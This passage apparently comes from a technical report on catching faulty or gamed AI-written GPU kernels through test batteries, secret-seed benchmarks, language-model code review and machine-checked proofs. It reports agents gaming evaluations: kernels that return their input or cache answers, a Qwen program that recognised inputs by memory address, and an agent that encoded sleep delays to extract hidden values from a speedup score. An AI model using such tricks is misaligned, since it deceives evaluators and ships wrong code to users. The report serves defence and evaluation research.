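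These checks require little more than another pass over the two outputs, but they can occasionally reject correct kernels. A 2% error limit suits the bf16 kernels that Agarwal and colleagues tested, but it would fail a correct 8-bit matrix product with an error of 3.5%. Relative error is also undefined where the correct output is zero, as it is for three of the level-2 problems.

### Twelve checks, three of them exact

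Shah and Shrestha's verifier runs the kernel many more times. The table lists its twelve checks. The gradient and hardware checks were not used in their audit because the audited kernels had no gradient code and the collection didn't include the compiler's resource data.

| What the check asks | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Is the output right for random values, zeros, a million, a millionth, barely representable numbers and long inputs? | tolerance |
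| Are the gradients right? | tolerance |
| Is the output right at other batch sizes, lengths and widths? | tolerance |
| Does the result stay close when the order of a sum changes? | tolerance |
| Does it stay close on an input built to punish a bad order? | tolerance |
| Is it right in fp32, fp16 and bf16? | tolerance |
| Does the kernel keep an fp32 running total when its inputs are fp16? | tolerance |
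| Are NaNs and infinities in the same places as in the reference, with the same signs? | exact |
| Does the kernel treat barely representable numbers as the reference does? | exact |
| Do five runs give identical bytes, in memory that no other output uses? | exact |
| Is the output on the same device as the input? | location |
| Does the compiled kernel fit the chip's registers and memory? | compiler data |

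A check with no tolerance can't be too loose or too tight, so the only possible dispute is whether the property it tests matters. Such checks caught 958 of the 1,487 kernels that passed KernelBench's test but failed the audit.

The NaN check can also catch shortcuts, because it shows which inputs the kernel used. A NaN in the input spreads to every output that depends on it. If one number in a softmax row is NaN, the row's total is NaN, so a correct kernel returns 393,216 NaNs. The chunked kernel returns only 1,024, and its other 383 chunks look normal. The harness has to place NaNs sparingly, since a NaN in every chunk would hide the fault again.

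Tests with infinite inputs would catch other kernels from the earlier sections. ReLU turns negative infinity into zero, whereas GPT-5.5's shortcut returns it unchanged. GELU of positive infinity is infinity, but the polynomial has a negative x⁴ term, so it returns negative infinity or NaN, depending on the order of the arithmetic. The running-product kernel stops at zero, so it misses any NaN or infinity later in the row.

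This check can also reject good kernels, including the one that replaces multiplication by a diagonal matrix with a scaling of each row. The reference multiplies the diagonal matrix's off-diagonal zeros by entries of the other matrix. Because zero times NaN is NaN, a single NaN in the other matrix fills a whole column of the output. The fast kernel skips those multiplications and returns only one NaN. It therefore fails the check, even though it matches the reference on ordinary finite inputs and its answer here is arguably better.

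Running a kernel several times on the same input can reveal timing and memory errors. The softmax kernel with the missing barrier lets some threads read a total before others have finished adding to it, so its output can change from run to run. This check misses any kernel that gives the same wrong answer each time, and it can reject a correct kernel whose threads add to a shared total in an order that varies between runs.

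A kernel that stores its first answer and returns it again can pass a test that repeats the same input. To catch this, the harness has to change the input values while keeping them at the same memory address. A related test keeps the first output, calls the kernel on a new input, and checks whether the first output has changed. This catches the matrix-multiplication kernel that returns the same block of memory on every call.

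Shah and Shrestha tested the verifier with nineteen kernels they broke on purpose. Some return their input, store an old answer, add in fp16, work at only one shape, turn an infinity into an ordinary number, or move the data to another device without reporting it. An automated test requires the verifier to reject all nineteen and also to accept the correct version, since a verifier that rejected everything would otherwise pass.

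This is a good safeguard against a later change that disables a check. It's weaker evidence about kernels the verifier's designers didn't foresee, because the same two people chose the tricks and wrote the checks. The verifier did find one fault they hadn't planted. Their own fused kernel took its number of channels from the input without comparing it with the size of the weights. They fixed it.

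### Inputs that the agent can't know

An agent can still fit a kernel to all twelve checks if it knows which inputs they use. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) describes an ETH Zurich benchmark that keeps its inputs secret. Its 722 tasks cover scientific computing, machine learning and loop optimisation, and agents write CPU or GPU programs for them.

The benchmark generates test inputs from two secret random seeds. An agent can call a scoring tool while it works, which uses one seed and returns only a speedup. The final grade uses the other seed. For each test, the benchmark draws new tensor sizes from a permitted range and draws the values from uniform, normal and lognormal distributions in turn. It also times the program on several different inputs, so returning a stored answer doesn't work.

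When Budanaz and colleagues weakened these rules, agents exploited the weaker rules. On a task with fixed inputs, the model Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program that stored its result and recognised the input by the input's memory address and a few sampled values. The program scored 5,309×, but only 20× on new inputs.

In another attempt, a Qwen agent tried to learn two hidden numbers from a scoring tool that returned only a speedup. The best method for the task depended on those numbers, so the agent submitted code that computed a delay from them and slept for that long, intending to work them out from the reported speedup. It gained nothing because the final grading used new numbers, and its final answer scored about 1×.

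Secret seeds don't help if the agent knows the distribution and the distribution is too narrow. In one task, a program had to find a match in an array, and the agents could read an input generator that always put the only match in the same region. Twelve final answers searched that region first and would have passed on any seed of that generator. The benchmark rejected them because its own hidden generator places an earlier match in every array, which the task allows. Similarly, testing ReLU on numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would never expose the kernel that returns its input, even with a secret seed.

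That kernel takes its shortcut only at the benchmark's shape. If the harness varies the sizes unpredictably in timing as well as in testing, the shortcut never runs and brings no benefit. A benchmark that times a fixed shape has to test the hidden values at that shape.

Budanaz and colleagues also check whether errors that pass one by one are too large in total. They require

|x − y| ≤ rtol × |y|

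which is a limit on the relative Frobenius error. It would stop a kernel that adds 0.01 to every output when typical outputs are 0.1. Each error is within KernelBench's original tolerance, but the total is 10% of the output. It would also reject an all-zero softmax.

The limit ignores the signs of the errors, so a kernel that makes every output too large by slightly less than rtol still passes. Comparing the kernel's average output with the reference's would catch it. Averaging a million outputs shrinks errors with random signs to about a thousandth of their size but leaves a one-sided error unchanged.

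Budanaz and colleagues adapted 494 tasks from older benchmarks and had to repair the inputs of 201. With some of the original inputs, the terms in a sum cancelled so much that no error tolerance could accept a correct sum computed in a different order and still reject a wrong answer.

Secrecy slows the agents' programs only slightly if the agents still get a score. Programs were about 12% slower when agents had no scoring tool and one submission than when they had unlimited use of both. With unlimited scores but only one submission, programs from the two models compared ran at 97% and 98% of the speed reached with unlimited use of both, which the researchers count as equivalent. Most of these comparisons used CPUs and all used open-weight models, so the exact slowdown may differ for GPU kernels.

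### Spending the expensive tests on the winners

Stress tests on many shapes take GPU time that a search could use for new kernels. In the Amazon team's search, the agents at first ran the robustness test themselves. Qu and colleagues estimate that this took a quarter of the time that agents held a GPU, when GPU access was the bottleneck. The team then moved the test into ordinary code outside the language model and ran it automatically on each new best kernel. After that, the test ran on nearly all of the new bests but only 2.6% of all candidates.

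That is a sensible way to limit testing, because a wrong kernel does the most damage once it becomes the best and others descend from it. Keeping the test outside the model also prevents an agent from declaring its own kernel correct. If a new best fails, the system stops treating it as the best and notifies the model that directs the search. The team dropped the kernel that overflowed fp16 on stress inputs this way, even though no correct kernel at the time was as fast.

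Before sending a kernel to the public leaderboard, the team repeated the robustness test on that exact file with 16 random seeds. It also ran NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which checks for memory errors and races (threads that read and write the same memory in an unpredictable order). Martínez and Sorensen found that the tool's race detector flags the softmax kernel without a barrier. The detector also reported races in NVIDIA's own matrix-multiplication kernels, probably by mistake, and it checks only the memory that threads share on the chip.

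Automatic checks still miss some faulty kernels. One kernel passed them all but was rejected in code review because it fell back on a library, and its replacement ran at 0.30 times the baseline's speed. The team's scoring code also had a bug that, for a while, made it count kernels as correct after testing them on too few shapes.

### Asking language models to read the code

A reviewer can see that a kernel uses the wrong index even if no test input reveals it. Zhang and colleagues gave the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the source code of the 453 kernels that passed their extended tests and still beat PyTorch, along with each kernel's reference implementation and its measured speed and memory use. Each model had to label every kernel as legitimate, as one of three kinds of hack, or as uncertain.

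| | GPT-5.5 flagged it | GPT-5.5 did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not | 34 | 405 |

The judges agreed on 91% of the kernels, but mostly because each passed nearly all of them. Both judges flagged only six of the 48 kernels that at least one flagged. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.18.

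Zhang and colleagues then read the six flagged kernels themselves and counted four as real hacks: the hinge-loss, running-product, NetVLAD and LSTM kernels. Those four are 0.9% of the 453; the paper's figure of 1.3% includes all six. The other two fixed a loop length to the benchmark's shape, which the researchers consider legitimate. The judges flagged them partly because they had been told to consider whether a kernel would be correct for inputs beyond the tested shapes.

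The disagreements also come largely from unclear standards. Most of GPT-5.5's 34 extra flags concerned NaNs and other edge cases, such as a maximum function that ignores NaN. Claude's eight concerned transposed convolutions whose kernels simplified the algebra incorrectly but stayed within tolerance. If Claude was right, those eight are near-miss implementations, because they pass while computing a different function from the reference. Zhang and colleagues also describe them as incorrect but leave them out of the four. Including them would raise the total to 12 (2.6%).

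The judging models don't seem to favour their own kernels. Between them they wrote four of the six, and both judges flagged all four. A judge can still give wrong reasons for a defensible verdict. For the running-product kernel, one judge incorrectly described what happens for inputs of 1 or more.

The audit doesn't show how many bad kernels both judges missed, because the manual review covered only the six that both had flagged. Shah and Shrestha similarly object that a language-model reviewer's rate of false accepts depends on the model and the kernel, so it needs measuring each time. Long code also makes review harder, and the median kernel from the Amazon team's search has about 7,000 lines. Language models are therefore good for finding kernels that deserve a closer look, but their verdicts are weak grounds for rejecting or trusting a kernel.

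### Proving a kernel correct

Martínez and Sorensen of Microsoft Research argue that testing is "fundamentally inadequate" however sophisticated it becomes, because the space of possible inputs is too large and an agent can exploit any gap between the test and the real requirement. They want AI-written kernels to come with a machine-checked proof.

Their tool is Kuiper, a framework for writing GPU programs in F★, a programming language whose compiler also checks proofs. For a matrix product, it works roughly like this:

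1. The author states what must be true when the kernel finishes, namely that the output equals the product of the two input matrices, whatever those matrices contain.
2. Each thread gets permission to read the inputs and to write one output cell. No other thread has permission to touch that cell, so two threads can't race to write it.
3. The author states what stays true inside the loop. After *l* steps, the running total equals the sum of the first *l* products.
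4. The software checks that each step preserves these statements, and that the cells together make up the full matrix product.
5. If the proof succeeds, Kuiper translates the program into CUDA.

Language models wrote almost all of the code for the 100 single-operation KernelBench tasks, revising it whenever the proof checker found an error. Every kernel passes KernelBench's tests and has a proof that it stays within its memory, has no races and computes the right function. For comparison, Martínez and Sorensen cite ProofWright, a tool that adds proofs to existing CUDA code. It proved that the code was safe for 74% of the same tasks, but that it computed the right function for only 14%.

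Nearly all the near-miss implementations in this report could not be proved correct this way, because the proof must cover every input. Returning the input differs from ReLU when the input is negative, a polynomial doesn't match GELU everywhere, and computing over part of a row isn't equivalent to computing over the whole row. The NetVLAD kernel's division by √32 would pass only if its author added the condition that no cluster's vector is zero, which would at least make the assumption visible.

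Some of the proofs are exact, but the approximate ones can miss rounding errors, because they guarantee that the algebra is right without limiting the numerical error. An approximate proof would presumably accept a one-pass variance, which is algebraically correct, even where cancellation leaves no correct digits. It would presumably also accept a running total kept in too few bits.

A mathematically correct kernel can also fail a numerical test. Martínez and Sorensen gave KernelBench a textbook matrix-multiplication kernel for its matrix-vector task, and it failed with a difference of 53.5. The kernel has no bug, but it adds the products in a different order from PyTorch. A proof would correctly show that it computes the right function, but a user might still find its errors too large, so a verified kernel still needs a numerical test.

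This approach still takes effort. People had to build the framework first, and an agent has to write in a specialised language and supply the statements that the checker needs. Martínez and Sorensen are also developing a library of verified parts so that later kernels can reuse earlier proofs. Supporting new hardware takes further work. Before starting their search, Qu and colleagues looked at the available formal tools and found none that could represent the asynchronous tensor-core operations of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The best tool would have covered about 16% of their problems.

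The usual objection to proofs is that they show only that a kernel meets its specification, which may be inadequate. Three of KernelBench's level-2 problems always have the answer zero, so a kernel that returns zeros would have a valid proof. If the specification treats numbers as real numbers, it doesn't cover NaNs. Someone must also translate the PyTorch reference into the specification, and an agent that writes both the specification and the kernel could make the specification easier to meet.

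A proof depends on its specification being right, but it is still stronger evidence than a test. The specification of a matrix product is one line that a person can read, and it stays the same for every kernel written for the task. A test depends on its reference in the same way, and it also raises the problem of choosing inputs.

Hidden random tests are a reasonable defence against shortcuts that make a kernel faster but wrong, because an agent that can't predict the inputs has trouble skipping work on them. If a kernel gives a wrong output on 1% of these inputs, the chance that it passes 300 independent draws is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Tests can't rule out deliberate sabotage, though. An agent can write a kernel that fails only when one particular number appears in the input, and no practical test would find it. Ruling that out would take a proof or a very careful reading of the code.

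### A recommended sequence

The following order puts cheap checks first and leaves the expensive ones for the kernels that survive:

1. Check the task itself. Drop it if the reference's output barely changes between draws or is small enough for zeros to pass.
2. On every candidate, limit the relative Frobenius error and the largest error, and test an invariant if there is one.
3. Run the kernel at the shape that the harness times, on hidden inputs with mixed signs and a wide range. Include inputs that are related to each other, such as predictions that match their targets.
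4. Insert a single NaN or infinity, repeat a run, and look for reused memory.
5. Try small and awkward shapes, and require either the right answer or an error message.
6. For each new fastest kernel, add extreme values, more seeds and a race detector, and investigate any speed that the hardware can't reach.
7. Have two language models read the survivors, and have a person settle whatever either of them flags.
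8. Ask for a proof if many people will rely on the kernel and the tools can handle it.

A kernel that fails only the NaN test should go to review rather than be rejected outright, because otherwise the sequence would reject the diagonal-matrix kernel.

The chunked softmax fails at step 2 because its relative Frobenius error is far above the limit. The GELU polynomial passes that step and fails at step 3, where its relative Frobenius error on standard normal inputs is at least 60%.

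The table shows which of the main checks would catch each of five kernels. Only the judges' verdict on the hinge-loss kernel comes from a published trial. The other entries are inferred from how each check works.

| Check | Chunked softmax | GELU polynomial | ReLU that returns its input | Hinge loss with the wrong index | Matrix product that reuses its output memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error on the benchmark's inputs | caught | missed | missed | missed | missed |
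| Invariant on the benchmark's inputs | caught | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Hidden inputs at the timed shape | caught | caught | caught | caught only if predictions and targets are related | missed |
| A single NaN or infinity | caught | caught | caught | caught about half the time | missed |
| Second call, then a look at the first output | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Small and awkward shapes | caught if rows are longer than 1,024 | missed | missed | caught | missed |
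| Two language models read the code | untested | untested | untested | caught | untested |
| Proof of the right function | caught | caught | caught | caught | depends on whether the proof covers the calling code |

Testing on a small tensor would catch the hinge-loss kernel and takes little compute. For an n × n table of predictions, the kernel's result typically differs from the correct average by about 0.41/n. That difference is far below the tolerance at the benchmark's size, but with 32 rows it is 0.013, more than six times the error Zhang and colleagues allow.
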